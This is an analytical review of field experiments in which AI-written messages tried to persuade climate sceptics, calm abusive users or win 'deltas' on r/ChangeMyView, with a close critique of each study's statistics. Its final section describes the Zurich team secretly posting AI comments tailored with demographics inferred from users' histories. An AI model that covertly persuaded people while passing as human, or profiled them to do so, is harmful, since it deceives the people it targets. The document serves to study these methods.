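### What the design could not measure

Zhong and colleagues could not have determined whether the replies changed anyone's mind, even if the replies had been flawless. The bots replied whenever the program found a term, so there was no random assignment and no control group. The researchers also do not report choosing at random which messages included a link. If the messages with links were about sea level and the others were about "alarmism", a difference in the responses could come from the topic rather than the link.

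A better filter would make random assignment easier. The program could first list the sceptical posts that qualify for a reply, then choose at random which of them get one. Researchers who instead discard off-topic replies afterwards, as this team did, have to apply the same filter to the posts that received no reply, or the two groups will not be comparable. It would also be wise to assign users rather than posts, since at least one sceptic in the Reddit study received more than one reply.

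The lack of any belief measure is harder to fix. Researchers could send a short survey by Reddit private message, but many regulars of a sceptic forum would presumably ignore it, and those who answered might be the friendlier ones.

The bots also did not continue the conversations they started. Many of their messages ended with a question, but when a sceptic answered it, the researchers only recorded the answer. The man in the ski-resort example, who objected that half the weather stations stand next to airports, would have received no reply, although climate scientists have a standard answer to that objection.

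## Who answered, in what tone, and how sceptics differed from supporters

Most of the bots' replies got an answer, and many of the answers addressed what the bot had written. Zhong and colleagues also report that sceptics responded better when they had been calm to begin with or when the reply linked to evidence, and worse when the reply contained certain words. But some of the figures behind these patterns contradict each other, and each pattern has a rival explanation that the study can't rule out.

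### Counts that do not add up

The team posted 62 replies. Of these, 42 were on topic and 42 drew an answer, though not necessarily the same 42. The person the bot had replied to wrote 29 of the answers, and other users wrote the rest. If the aim is to reach the person who made the claim, 29 out of 62 (47%) is therefore a more relevant figure than 42 out of 62 (68%). In all, the researchers counted 72 users who joined in, 57 of them sceptics and 15 supporters.

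The more detailed figures do not fit together.

| What the researchers counted | Figures they give |
|---|---|
| Replies to sceptics | 30, 40 and 49 |
| Replies to sceptics that contained a link | 19 and 22 |
| Answers from sceptics | 30 and 35 |
| Replies to supporters | 12 |
| Answers from supporters | 9 and 10 |

If the bots sent 30 replies to sceptics and 12 to supporters, the total matches the 42 on-topic replies, but 30 replies are too few for 35 to have been answered. If they sent 40 to sceptics, 35 answers are possible, but the total rises to 52, ten more than the number of on-topic replies. That would fit if the researchers had removed only ten of the 20 off-topic replies at that stage. If they sent 49, the total is 61, which may include nearly everything the bots posted. These explanations are guesses, and only the raw data could show which figure is right.

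The labels for individual users are also doubtful. The researchers attribute almost the same remark, about "bought-off scientists", to two sceptics, labelled D40 and D52, who may be the same person.

The basic finding about attention still holds. Even if all 20 off-topic replies drew an answer, 22 of the 42 on-topic replies did too, which is just over half. The quotations are still valid examples of what sceptics write to a bot, because they do not depend on any total. The comparisons between kinds of message, or between sceptics and supporters, are much less reliable.

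### Reply rates

The only reply rates the researchers report separately for the two groups use the figures of 40 and 12. Sceptics answered 35 of 40 replies (88%) and supporters answered 9 of 12 (75%). With so few replies, the true rates could be quite different. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If *x* of *n* replies drew an answer, one standard formula is

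interval = [*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*x*(*n* − *x*) ÷ *n* + 0.96)] ÷ (*n* + 3.84).

For sceptics this gives (36.92 ± 4.53) ÷ 43.84, or about 74% to 95%, and for supporters (10.92 ± 3.51) ÷ 15.84, or about 47% to 91%. A similar calculation puts the gap between the groups anywhere from supporters answering 9 percentage points more often to sceptics answering 42 points more often, so the study can't show which group was more likely to answer.

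Even these ranges are too narrow, because some users received several replies and the formula treats each reply as if it went to a different person. The sceptics' rate also depends on the denominator. If the bots sent them 49 replies, it falls to 71%, slightly below the supporters' rate.

Sceptics' answers averaged 52 words and supporters' 30, although lengths varied widely in both groups. The researchers also scored how much vocabulary each answer shared with the bot's message, from 0 to 1, giving more weight to distinctive words. The averages were 0.54 for sceptics and 0.52 for supporters, so most answers seem to have been on topic. A high score does not indicate agreement, since a sceptic who reused the bot's terms to argue against it would also score highly.

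### A test of tone that could only detect a very large difference

To compare the tone of the two groups, the researchers ran the answers through an emotion classifier and sorted its labels into positive, neutral and negative. They then applied a t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the variation expected from chance alone. The result was t(38) = 1.03, where 38 is the number of answers (30 from sceptics and 10 from supporters) minus two. With that many answers, *t* conventionally has to exceed about 2 for a difference to count as statistically significant, so the difference in tone was not significant.

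This does not mean that sceptics and supporters sounded alike. The size of the difference follows from the test result:

difference in SD = *t* × √(1/30 + 1/10) = 1.03 × 0.365 = 0.38.

The gap of 0.38 SD is sizeable, but the researchers do not report which group was more positive. The 95% interval runs from 1.12 SD in the observed direction to 0.36 SD in the opposite direction, so the true difference could be very large or zero.

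We can also calculate how large a true difference would have to be for such a test to detect it reliably, meaning four times out of five:

detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/30 + 1/10) = 1.02 SD.

If the groups differed by about 1 standard deviation (SD), the average member of the friendlier group would be friendlier than 84% of the other group. If the true difference were 0.4 SD, the test would fail to detect it about four times out of five. The researchers acknowledge that the small sample may explain the result.

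The classifier also makes errors, and it is unclear which one the team used. They call it both EmoRoBERTa and EmoBERT, and cite a paper about a third model, EmoBERTa. A public model that arpanghoshal describes in *EmoRoBERTa* has 28 labels, but they do not include "engaged", which Zhong and colleagues give as an example of a positive label. That model's average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, is 49%, where 100% is perfect.

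The emotion classifier learned from the 58,000 Reddit comments in *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020). That paper's own model scored 46% on individual emotions and 69% when they were merged into four broad groups, so sorting the labels into three categories probably helped the Reddit team. But the collection contains only comments of 3 to 30 tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks), much shorter than the average answer from a sceptic. Curiosity is a particular problem, because when the paper's model labelled a comment as curious, human raters had done the same only 40% of the time.

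Zhong and colleagues report an average tone but no overall rate of hostile replies, which would have been easier to interpret. For comparison, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, found some hostility in 21% of chatbot conversations with Reddit users who had posted toxic comments.

### Sorting people by how they reacted

Zhong and colleagues define sceptics as users who oppose the opinions in the bot's message and reject climate science, and describe supporters as people "who supported our post". This sorts people partly by how they reacted to the bot, so every comparison between the two groups will tend to show that they reacted differently.

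Mistaking friendly sceptics for supporters can make supporters seem friendlier than sceptics even when the two groups are equally friendly. Suppose that 30 sceptics and 9 supporters answer a bot, and that a third of each group is friendly (10 sceptics and 3 supporters). If the researchers mistake 4 of the friendly sceptics for supporters, they will count 6 friendly answers from 26 supposed sceptics (23%) and 7 from 13 supposed supporters (54%).

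The researchers analysed all the earlier posts of users who had posted before the bot arrived, and could use them to judge whether those users were sceptics or supporters. For users who joined later, the only evidence may have been their reaction to the bot. A sceptic among them whom the bot persuaded immediately would have looked like a supporter, so the method could hide the persuasion that the researchers hoped to see.

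Such mistakes are common even in randomised experiments. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2019) reviewed experimental articles in three political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In almost half of them, researchers selected or grouped participants, or adjusted the results, using something measured after the treatment. This can bias a result by any amount and in either direction. On Reddit, researchers could avoid the problem by having someone who has not seen the users' answers classify them only by what they wrote before the bot replied.

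Judging tone only among people who answered creates a similar bias. In *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, Coppock (2018) gives the example of an experiment in which researchers emailed election officials under Latino and non-Latino white names to ask about voting rules. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails from Latino names and 70.5% of those from white names. Among the officials who answered, those writing to Latino names were 3.5 percentage points less likely to be friendly, a gap that chance could explain. But the officials who answered Latino names may have differed from those who answered white names. When Coppock kept everyone in the comparison by counting silence as "not friendly", the gap grew to 6.1 points, which was unlikely to be due to chance.

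On Reddit, a link might lead irritable sceptics to ignore the bot. The replies it still got would then be friendlier on average, even if the link made no one friendlier.

### Links to evidence

The pattern about links would be the most useful of those reported, if true. Zhong and colleagues write that 19 of the 49 replies to sceptics contained evidence, and that 13 of the 19 people who received one (68%, 95% interval 46% to 85%) showed a positive attitude and discussed details of the source. They give no matching count for replies without a link, so there is no baseline for the 68%.

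A "positive" response could mean that a sceptic engaged with the evidence without conceding anything. The researchers' main example is D2, who read a linked article on sea level and rejected it. D2 objected that its conclusion about the cause rested on ruling out alternatives such as sinking land, and that it used "weasel words" like "could" and "most likely". D24 read a linked article closely and accused "the alarmists" of hiding things in the details. D42 responded to evidence from climate scientists by recalling a job measuring light and heat transfer, in which the models had not matched the measurements.

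D2 also received a reply without a link, and responded by asking what evidence supported the claim and pointing out that scientists had fully studied only a handful of the world's 400,000 glaciers. D2 dismissed the argument as speculation both times. The link seems to have changed only the reason D2 gave, which was cautious wording for the reply with a link and lack of evidence for the reply without one.

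The rival explanation is the subject of the bot's message. The researchers present five exchanges with sceptics as illustrations of their findings.

| Sceptic | Subject of the bot's message | Link? | The sceptic's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D21 | How fast the sea is rising | Yes | Friendly: things look the same as in childhood |
| D28 | How fast the sea is rising | Yes | Calm: the change is slow enough to adapt to |
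| D18 | "Alarmist" narratives | Yes | Hostile: the evidence is "compelling bullshit" |
| D24 | "Alarmist" language | No | Dismissive: the bot has presented no evidence |
| D27 | "Alarmist" dialogue | No | Combative: the bot should consider the fossil record |

Both mild answers followed a message about sea level, and all three sharp ones followed a message about alarmism. The rudest answer followed the alarmism message with a link. These five hand-picked examples can't establish that the subject affected the tone more than the link did, but they fit that explanation better than the researchers' own.

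A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. Sceptics who get no source often ask for one, and a bot that includes a link at least avoids an argument about whether any evidence exists. Onlookers probably learn more from an argument about a particular article. To find out whether links also improve the tone, researchers would have to add them at random to otherwise identical messages.

### Words that seem to provoke

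The researchers also report that sceptics often responded emotionally (8 of 57) when the bot used terms such as "alarmist" or "climate scientists". D11, for example, reacted to "climate scientists" by calling them proven liars who falsify data. When the bot instead asked how today's sea-level rise compared with that of the mid-Holocene, D26 argued at length, complained about failed predictions and brought up the history of Fremantle harbour in Australia.

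The figure of 8 in 57 is hard to use because the 57 include sceptics who never received a message with one of these words. We would need the share of emotional answers among sceptics who received such a message, and the share among those who did not.

Messages about alarmism were also likely to be met with anger however the bot worded them. "Climate alarmism" was one of the terms that triggered a reply from the bot, so sceptics who got such a message had usually been writing about alarmism themselves. Many were presumably annoyed already, and the bot's wording may not have made them any angrier.

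Such a message could also reach someone who was not a sceptic because, as Xu (2026) cautions in *Measuring climate backlash in Twitter and Reddit archives*, counting terms such as "alarmism" does not identify a writer's position. One bot raised "alarmist messages" with S8, a supporter who had been writing about rising temperatures. S8 answered that the situation was alarming and listed wildfires in Canada and deadly heat in Texas.

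A second possibility is that sceptics react to the claim rather than the vocabulary. D40 wrote a detailed and fairly cheerful post blaming rising temperatures on population growth. The bot replied that there was a scientific consensus about greenhouse gases, and D40 answered that there was no consensus, only paid-off scientists. The bot had contradicted D40 outright, whereas the message about the mid-Holocene only asked a question. "Most experts disagree with you" might have annoyed D40 just as much. D42, who got a message about decades of data from climate scientists, answered thoughtfully.

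Avoiding the word "alarmist" is still sensible advice, since leaving it out has no downside. The words "climate scientists" are harder to avoid, because describing the evidence honestly means mentioning at some point who collected it.

### The poster's mood

The researchers used the classifier to identify 15 sceptics whose original posts were neutral or curious. After the bot's reply, 11 of them kept the same tone and 4 became more positive. The researchers conclude that the bot kept these users open to conversation. D26, for instance, had asked how to make sense of polar bears that were supposed to be in decline but were not. After a reply with linked evidence on sea level, D26 engaged in a serious discussion. By contrast, the researchers classed the original post by D18 ("compelling bullshit") as emotional.

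People who are calm in one comment tend to be calm in the next, though, with or without a bot. A control group would show how many of the 15 would have stayed calm after an ordinary reply, or after none. The researchers' remark that most sceptics' emotional state stayed the same or improved has the same problem. Someone who posts in a rage is likely to be somewhat less angry an hour later, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean, and this can make any response to angry people look soothing.

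A before-and-after comparison is possible only for sceptics who wrote the original post and then answered the bot, so 57 is again the wrong denominator. Original posters wrote 29 of the answers, and nine of those were supporters, which leaves about 20 sceptics. Fifteen out of 20 would mean that most of the sceptics who could be compared were calm from the start.

The count of four users who became more positive is also less reliable than it looks. Zhong and colleagues class curiosity as neutral in one part of the paper and as positive in another, while Demszky and colleagues treat it as ambiguous. A sceptic who went from "neutral" to "curious" would count as an improvement if curiosity is classed as positive, but as no change if it is classed as neutral. With a count this small, reclassifying one or two users would change the result substantially.

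Calm people are still quite likely to make better conversation partners. That would help an experimenter decide whom to approach, but it is not evidence that the bot's reply calmed anyone.

### What supporters did with the replies

Several of the supporters the bots replied to took the chance to say more. When a bot mentioned the role of greenhouse gases, S12 explained that carbon dioxide and methane were the problem, not water vapour, and another time added a link. S2 praised a linked article for its history of the greenhouse effect. Another user, in a discussion about sea level, explained that melting ice caps reflect less sunlight, which adds to the warming.

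Sometimes a supporter defended the bot. When one sceptic (D52) dismissed the consensus, a supporter (S5) replied that the consensus was strong whether 97% or 88% of climate scientists agreed. The bots never wrote a second message, so D52's claim would have gone unanswered without S5.

The researchers see this as a promising role for such systems, and suggest building a shared collection of evidence to make supporters' work easier. The idea is attractive partly because a human ally can follow up an objection and has a standing in the forum that a new bot account lacks. But most of these supporters were already arguing for climate science when the bot found them, and the study can't show that they wrote more than they would have otherwise. Several of the published examples also come from S12, so the pattern may come from a few talkative people. The researchers found no link between the supporters'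 answers and the content of the bot's messages, but with only about ten answers they would probably have missed a link even if it existed.

### No visible change of mind

Zhong and colleagues mention only in passing, while discussing linked evidence, that their replies did not change sceptics' opinions. None of the sceptics they quote concedes a point about the climate. Even the friendliest, D21, who called the bot "my friend", did not believe that the sea had risen.

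None of the 35 answers from sceptics contained a concession, but up to about 8% of sceptics who answer such a bot could still be willing to admit publicly that it had a point. At a rate of 8%, the chance of seeing no admission in 35 answers is 0.92^35, or about 5%, so higher rates are unlikely. A bot that won a public concession from one sceptic in 20 would be a considerable success, yet a study of this size would find no concessions about one time in six.

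## Hostile replies and later behaviour in larger deployments

The climate bots of 2023 posted one message at a time, and their operators recorded only the replies. Two larger field experiments measured people's behaviour for weeks after an AI-written message and compared it with that of a control group. Both aimed to make people less abusive online, not to change their beliefs about the climate. The messages written by language models did not detectably reduce abusive posting in either experiment.

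### Private conversations about a removed comment

Between August 2023 and April 2024, Foote and colleagues invited 7,393 users of seven large subreddits, including r/futurology, r/india and r/tifu, to talk to a chatbot without payment. Each user had posted a comment that moderators had removed and Google's Perspective classifier had rated as toxic. The moderators had agreed to the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned the 893 people who accepted either to a private conversation with a bot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, or to a control group that had no conversation.

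In the first wave, each bot quoted the user's removed comment and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" Some bots then told stories about the harm toxic comments do, others cited the forum's rules and norms, and others had no set strategy. Many users found the bots condescending, and one asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

For the second wave, the researchers made the bots more casual and told them not to dwell on the removed comment. These bots opened by asking what makes an online conversation productive, or whether the user had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of.

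| | First wave (about the removed comment) | Second wave (about online behaviour in general) |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | 1,995 | 5,398 |
| People who accepted | 396 (20%) | 497 (9%) |
| People assigned to a bot | 305 | 248 |
| Conversations rated for tone | 272 | 185 |
| Share with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Share with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |

The fourth row is lower than the third because the researchers did not rate conversations in which the user never answered the opening question.

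The gentler approach looks far better, but it also attracted fewer people. To allow for that, we can estimate how many reflective conversations 1,000 invitations would produce if everyone who accepted talked to a bot:

reflective conversations = 1,000 × share who accept × share who answer the bot × share who reflect.

This gives about 21 reflective conversations for the first wave (1,000 × 0.198 × 0.89 × 0.12) and about 23 for the second (1,000 × 0.092 × 0.75 × 0.34). The same calculation gives about 51 hostile conversations for the first wave and 8 for the second. So the gentler approach may have attracted fewer people who wanted an argument, without making anyone more reflective. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two waves, so they can't tell whether the approach made people more reflective or only changed who replied.

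"Reflection" also included replies that showed no remorse. Some users changed their tone. One defended a comment as a response to disgusting messages, then agreed with the bot that the comment had gone too far. But others understood their behaviour and saw nothing wrong with it, such as a user who enjoyed being able to "vent out vitriol" from behind a keyboard.

### The following month

Foote and colleagues compared each person's comments across Reddit in the four weeks before and after the removal. In both waves, the bots had no significant effect on the average toxicity of people's comments, the share of comments that were toxic, the chance of another removal, or how much people posted.

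The confidence intervals show how large an effect on average toxicity the study could have missed. The published estimates are in units of two standard deviations, so they are doubled here to give effects in SD. In the first wave, people assigned to a bot became 0.09 SD less toxic relative to the control group, with a 95% interval from 0.32 SD less to 0.15 SD more. In the second, they became 0.05 SD more toxic, with an interval from 0.13 SD less to 0.22 SD more. The first wave's results are therefore consistent with a useful improvement, while those from the second, which had the better conversations, are consistent with only a small one.

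The study could still have missed a larger improvement among a minority. Only about a quarter of the people assigned to a bot in the second wave had a reflective conversation. If only they had improved, by 0.5 SD, the average for the whole group would have moved by about 0.13 SD, which is at the edge of what the study could exclude. But there is little sign of such an improvement. People who reflected were 13 percentage points more likely than others to have another comment removed in the first wave and 2 points less likely in the second, and chance could explain both differences.

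The researchers consider several reasons why good conversations did not lead to better behaviour. People may have told the bot what they thought it wanted to hear. They may also have been sincere but failed to follow through, since many already knew their comments were abusive. Or the people who had good conversations may have rarely offended anyway, and so had little room to improve. The researchers call this last explanation compelling, and support it with their finding that people with a more toxic history tended to have more hostile conversations.

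This last explanation is probably incomplete. A toxic history did not significantly predict whether someone would reflect. The researchers' models also imply that roughly 60% to 70% of the control group had another comment removed within the month, though not necessarily for abuse, so many participants had room to improve.

### Public replies to hateful posts on X

The climate bots replied publicly to people who had not asked for a reply. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested similar replies on X (formerly Twitter). *Counterspeech* means answering a hateful post instead of removing it. In June and July 2024, the researchers searched for hateful posts, checked them by hand, and randomly assigned the users who wrote them to one of five groups. The analysis covers 2,664 users.

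The control group got no reply. Everyone else got one reply, which either appealed to their empathy or warned that such posts could damage their reputation. Half of these replies were *generic*, picked at random from five prewritten messages. The other half were *tailored*, written for the particular post by Llama 3, an open-weights model from Meta. For example, a user who called Joe Biden a Nazi was told that using the word without evidence was disrespectful to the millions who suffered under the real regime.

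The researchers then followed the users for two weeks.

| | No reply | Generic empathy | Tailored empathy | Generic warning | Tailored warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who deleted the post | 7.1% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 7.7% | 5.2% |
| Later hateful posts per user | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Change in toxicity of posts | +3.4% | +3.0% | +9.7% | +1.9% | +4.5% |

The "backfire" in the title mostly refers to tailored replies doing worse than generic ones. After adjusting for users' earlier behaviour, Bär and colleagues found that people who got a tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than people who got a generic one (p = 0.032). Tailored empathy raised toxicity by 2.8 percentage points more than generic empathy did (p = 0.048). Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two kinds of reply had the same effect.

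The evidence of harm is much weaker when tailored replies are compared with no reply. No kind of tailored reply significantly increased hateful posts or toxicity. People who got tailored empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post (p = 0.035), but generic empathy had almost the same effect (2.6 points, p = 0.055), so the language model was probably not the cause. Only the generic warning had a clear benefit, reducing hateful posts by about one per user (p = 0.022).

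Even these findings are tentative. For each of three outcomes, the researchers compared four kinds of reply with no reply, and two kinds of tailored reply with their generic versions, making 18 main comparisons. If no reply had any effect, about one comparison would be expected to reach p < 0.05 by chance. Four did, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, but none would pass a strict correction for 18 tests, which requires a p-value below 0.003. The difference between tailored and generic warnings was also no longer significant (p = 0.107) in a further analysis that treated paying subscribers to X separately.

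If tailored replies did do worse, the reason is unclear. Bär and colleagues suggest that users recognised the text as AI-written and felt deceived, but they did not ask the users. They also had no tailored replies written by people, so they could not separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of AI authorship. Tailored replies may also sound more like accusations. The generic warnings mostly contain advice that could apply to anyone, such as a reminder that employers may read old posts. One tailored warning included the user's own slur and a statement that he was promoting antisemitism. If people resent being told exactly what they got wrong, that is a problem for climate bots, because a counterargument has to specify which claim is wrong.

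Earlier experiments with prewritten messages were more encouraging, though their results conflict on what works. Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, randomly assigned 1,350 Twitter users and found that appeals to empathy reduced later hate speech by about 0.1 SD. They found no consistent effect of warnings, nearly the reverse of the result on X three years later. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, tested four strategies on the senders of 2,102 xenophobic messages and also reported less hate speech. Bär and colleagues think X may have become more hostile in the meantime. Another possible explanation is that the effects are small and vary a good deal between experiments.

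### Why raters preferred tailored replies

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, published by Cima, Miaschi and colleagues in July 2026, seems to contradict the experiment on X. They had an older Llama model answer 128 toxic comments from five political subreddits. They built 36 versions of the system and asked about 4,800 paid participants to rate replies from seven of them. The best version also gave the model the preceding messages in the discussion and ten of the commenter's past comments. Raters who saw only the comment and the reply judged this version's replies significantly more likely than generic ones to bring the commenter back to a civil conversation.

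However, the two studies use the word "generic" differently. Bär and colleagues use it for a prewritten message that isn't adapted to the post. Cima and colleagues use it for a reply that a model generated from the toxic comment alone, which Bär and colleagues call tailored.

| | Bär and colleagues | Cima and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten message | "Generic" | Not tested |
| Model sees only the post | "Tailored" | "Generic" |
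| Model also sees the discussion or the user's history | Not tested | "Contextualised" |
| Who judged or reacted | Authors of hateful posts | Paid raters |
| Outcome | Deletions and later posts | Guesses about persuasion |

Both results can therefore be right. A prewritten message may work better than a reply based on one post, and a reply based on more context may work better than either.

The difference in measured outcomes matters more. Cima and colleagues never posted their replies, so their raters had to guess how somebody else would react. The raters agreed very little with one another. A user may find a reply that quotes their own history creepy, even if a bystander admires it. The researchers say their results concern perceived persuasiveness.

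More tailoring did not always help, even by the raters' scores. Four of the six contextualised versions scored worse than the generic one, and all four used models with extra training on example replies or Reddit conversations. One of these models imitated Reddit's style so closely that 91% of its replies contained nothing resembling moderation and 9% were themselves toxic. *Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that contextualised replies could beat generic ones without compromising other qualities. The 2026 paper adds that personalisation is effective "but not uniformly so".

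These studies give climate experimenters little reason to give a bot the sceptic's posting history. It might help the bot tailor its reply to the sceptic, but none of the studies shows that it improves the sceptic's response, and it would give suspicious forum members another reason to object.

### Corrections and personal attacks

Counterspeech criticises how people talk, while a climate counterargument disputes a fact. A closer precedent is a 2021 experiment in which Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues replied to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news, linking to a fact-checking website in each reply. Afterwards, the users retweeted news from less reliable sources, and their retweets became more partisan and toxic. The posts they wrote themselves did not change significantly.

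This is a backfire in behaviour, but it doesn't show that anyone believed the false story more strongly. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that a public correction shifts a person's attention from accuracy to social concerns, such as looking foolish. Retweeting takes one click and little thought, which may be why the effect appeared in retweets and not in people's own posts. The replies were also short and contained little argument. A current language model might do better, or its longer replies might irritate people just as much.

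Since then, users of X have begun to correct others by tagging Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, under a post and asking whether the claim is true. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 such corrections with 50 that people had written in their own words, and checked whether anyone had personally attacked the corrector within 24 hours. The false claims concerned elections, vaccines, immigrants and crime, mass shootings, and climate change.

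People attacked the corrector after 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) and after none of the 50 that involved Grok. For climate denial, they did so after 6 of the 10 human corrections and none of the 10 that involved Grok. With so few corrections, the true rates for climate could range from about 31% to 83% for human corrections and from 0% to 28% for Grok.

Several features of the study probably exaggerate this contrast. Users chose whether to involve Grok, and someone who asks "is this true?" is usually less confrontational than someone who writes "this is false", yet the study counted both as corrections. It also counted only attacks on the person who made the correction, so an insult aimed at Grok may not have been counted.

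The selection of cases may also have mattered. Caramancion included only corrections that had received at least one reply. A human correction usually needs a reply from another person to qualify. If Grok's own automatic answer counted as a reply, a correction involving Grok could qualify with no human response, and therefore no attacks to count.

Researchers could test the idea properly by randomly presenting the same correction as either a person's own words or an answer from Grok, then counting the insults each version receives. A climate bot would probably still receive some insults, since Foote and colleagues found hostility towards their chatbots even among people who had agreed to talk to them.

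### Public and private replies

In a private conversation, a sceptic can concede a point without losing standing in the forum, and the bot can answer objections. Foote and colleagues expected private conversations to work better than public counterspeech for reasons like these, but they did not test public replies. Comparing their results with those of the experiment on X can't show which works better, because the two experiments also differed in platform, message, sender and participants.

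Most people ignore private messages. Between 80% and 91% of the users Foote and colleagues invited did not take part, even though the invitation came through the moderators' official channel. A sceptic forum's moderators would be unlikely to let a climate bot use that channel, and an invitation from an unknown account would presumably attract fewer participants. A public reply doesn't require the user to accept an invitation, though the user may still ignore it.

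Public replies can also affect onlookers. In Poland, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues posted 753 AI-written replies under tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees (*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, 2023). Engagement fell by more than 20% on original tweets with at least ten views. That could limit the reach of a hateful tweet without changing its author. The effect might well be the opposite in r/climateskeptics, where opposing posts attract extra comments and a bot's reply could keep a sceptical claim in view for longer.

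An experimenter could compare public replies with private messages by sending people the same counterargument in one form or the other at random. The comparison should include everyone assigned to each form, whether or not they read the message (an intention-to-treat analysis), because private messages could otherwise look more effective by reaching only people willing to engage.

### What probably applies to climate sceptics

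The result most likely to carry over is that a good conversation does not necessarily change later behaviour. The likely reasons, such as politeness and habit, are not specific to abuse. A sceptic who thanks a bot and openly considers its evidence could easily post the same claim again the next week.

When Foote and colleagues raised a specific comment in their invitations, more people responded than when they asked a general question, but more of the responses were hostile and the conversations were less calm. This pattern probably also applies to climate bots. A bot that attacks a sceptic's latest post may get a high reply rate partly by provoking people, while one that asks what evidence the sceptic finds most convincing may get fewer but better answers.

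The success of warnings is much less relevant. The generic warnings on X worked, if they did, by reminding people that they could lose a job or a friend over hateful posts. *Short of Suspension*, an earlier Twitter experiment, similarly found that warning users about suspension reduced hateful language for a week. Doubting climate science breaks no rule in a sceptic forum and usually earns approval there, so a bot has no comparable consequence to warn of. Deletions are also a poor measure, since few sceptics are likely to be ashamed of a post their forum liked.

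It is harder to say whether counterarguments would make sceptics' behaviour worse. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) contrasts studies in which counterspeech reduced hate speech with studies of contact between political opponents, which found either no effect or more polarisation. Contact between opponents may be the better comparison in the United States, where climate scepticism closely follows party lines. The experiment by Mosleh and colleagues supports this comparison because it also concerned political claims and factual corrections, though it measured what people shared rather than what they believed.

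A climate experiment could follow users for four weeks, as Foote and colleagues did, to see whether they repeat the claim that the bot disputed. In the ski-resort example, researchers would check whether the man still cites late snow as evidence against warming. They would have to look across all of Reddit, because a user who finds the bot annoying might take the claim to a forum where the bot does not post.

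## Recording a changed mind: the r/ChangeMyView experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView. The plainest version won a delta, the forum's marker for a changed view, 17% of the time, compared with 3% for comments by people. This appears to be the closest any field experiment has come to counting how many minds AI-written replies change in a forum. But the gap between AI and human comments shrinks a good deal if we allow for the posts the researchers dropped. Everyone who started a discussion there had also asked strangers to argue with them.

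### What a delta records

Anyone who awards a delta has to explain how the comment changed their view. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) covers deltas from 2013 to 2015. In discussions where challengers had written at least ten replies, about 30% of posters awarded one. *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues, 2023) covers nearly 40,000 posts on social and political topics, 47% of which led to a delta.

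*Change My View?* distinguishes full reversals, revised positions and concessions that leave the original view intact, but all three earn a delta. The Zurich researchers give the example of a user who thought that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. One commenter objected that unequal pay would cause resentment in schools. The user thanked the commenter for pointing out "factors that I previously ignored" and awarded a delta, without giving up the idea of unequal pay.

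Posters may also give some deltas as a reward for good manners. In the data behind *Change My View?*, comments that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to win a delta, while those that challenged the poster's assumptions or relied on logic and evidence were less likely to. Another possible explanation is that courteous arguments persuade better.

Other changes of mind go unrecorded. A poster who moves from 80% sure to 60% sure may not think the shift deserves a delta, and one who is persuaded a week later may never return to the discussion to award one. Other users can award deltas too, but those who read without commenting do not.

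A delta also doesn't show whether the change lasted. Petruzzellis and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by following users' activity for a year. After reporting a change of view, users were roughly 20% more likely to leave r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. Some deltas therefore seem to accompany a real shift in views, though these users may already have been drifting away from the forum.

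### How the researchers wrote and posted the comments

The only account of the results is *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract that the researchers wrote anonymously while the experiment was still running. They withdrew it from public view within days of the forum's moderators revealing the experiment, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The abstract describes these steps:

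1. A language model screened new posts and rejected any that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of comment, balancing the groups by topic and reading difficulty.
3. Language models wrote 16 candidate comments for each post.
4. Another model compared the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
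5. An account posted the winner, typically about 15 minutes later. A researcher reviewed every comment.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 wrote the *generic* and *personalised* comments. For generic comments, the models received only the post. For personalised ones, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The *community-style* comments came from a version of GPT-4o further trained on comments that had won deltas.

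The accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers dropped every post that somebody later deleted, which left 478, or 45%.

| | Share that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Community style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Comments by people | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The researchers randomly assigned posts to one of three kinds of AI comment, so the comparison among those kinds is the soundest part of the experiment. If each group contained about 159 posts, the personalised comments did between 7 percentage points worse and 10 points better than the generic ones. The study therefore can't show whether the personal information helped, but there is no sign of a large benefit, which is one more reason not to give a climate bot the sceptic's history.

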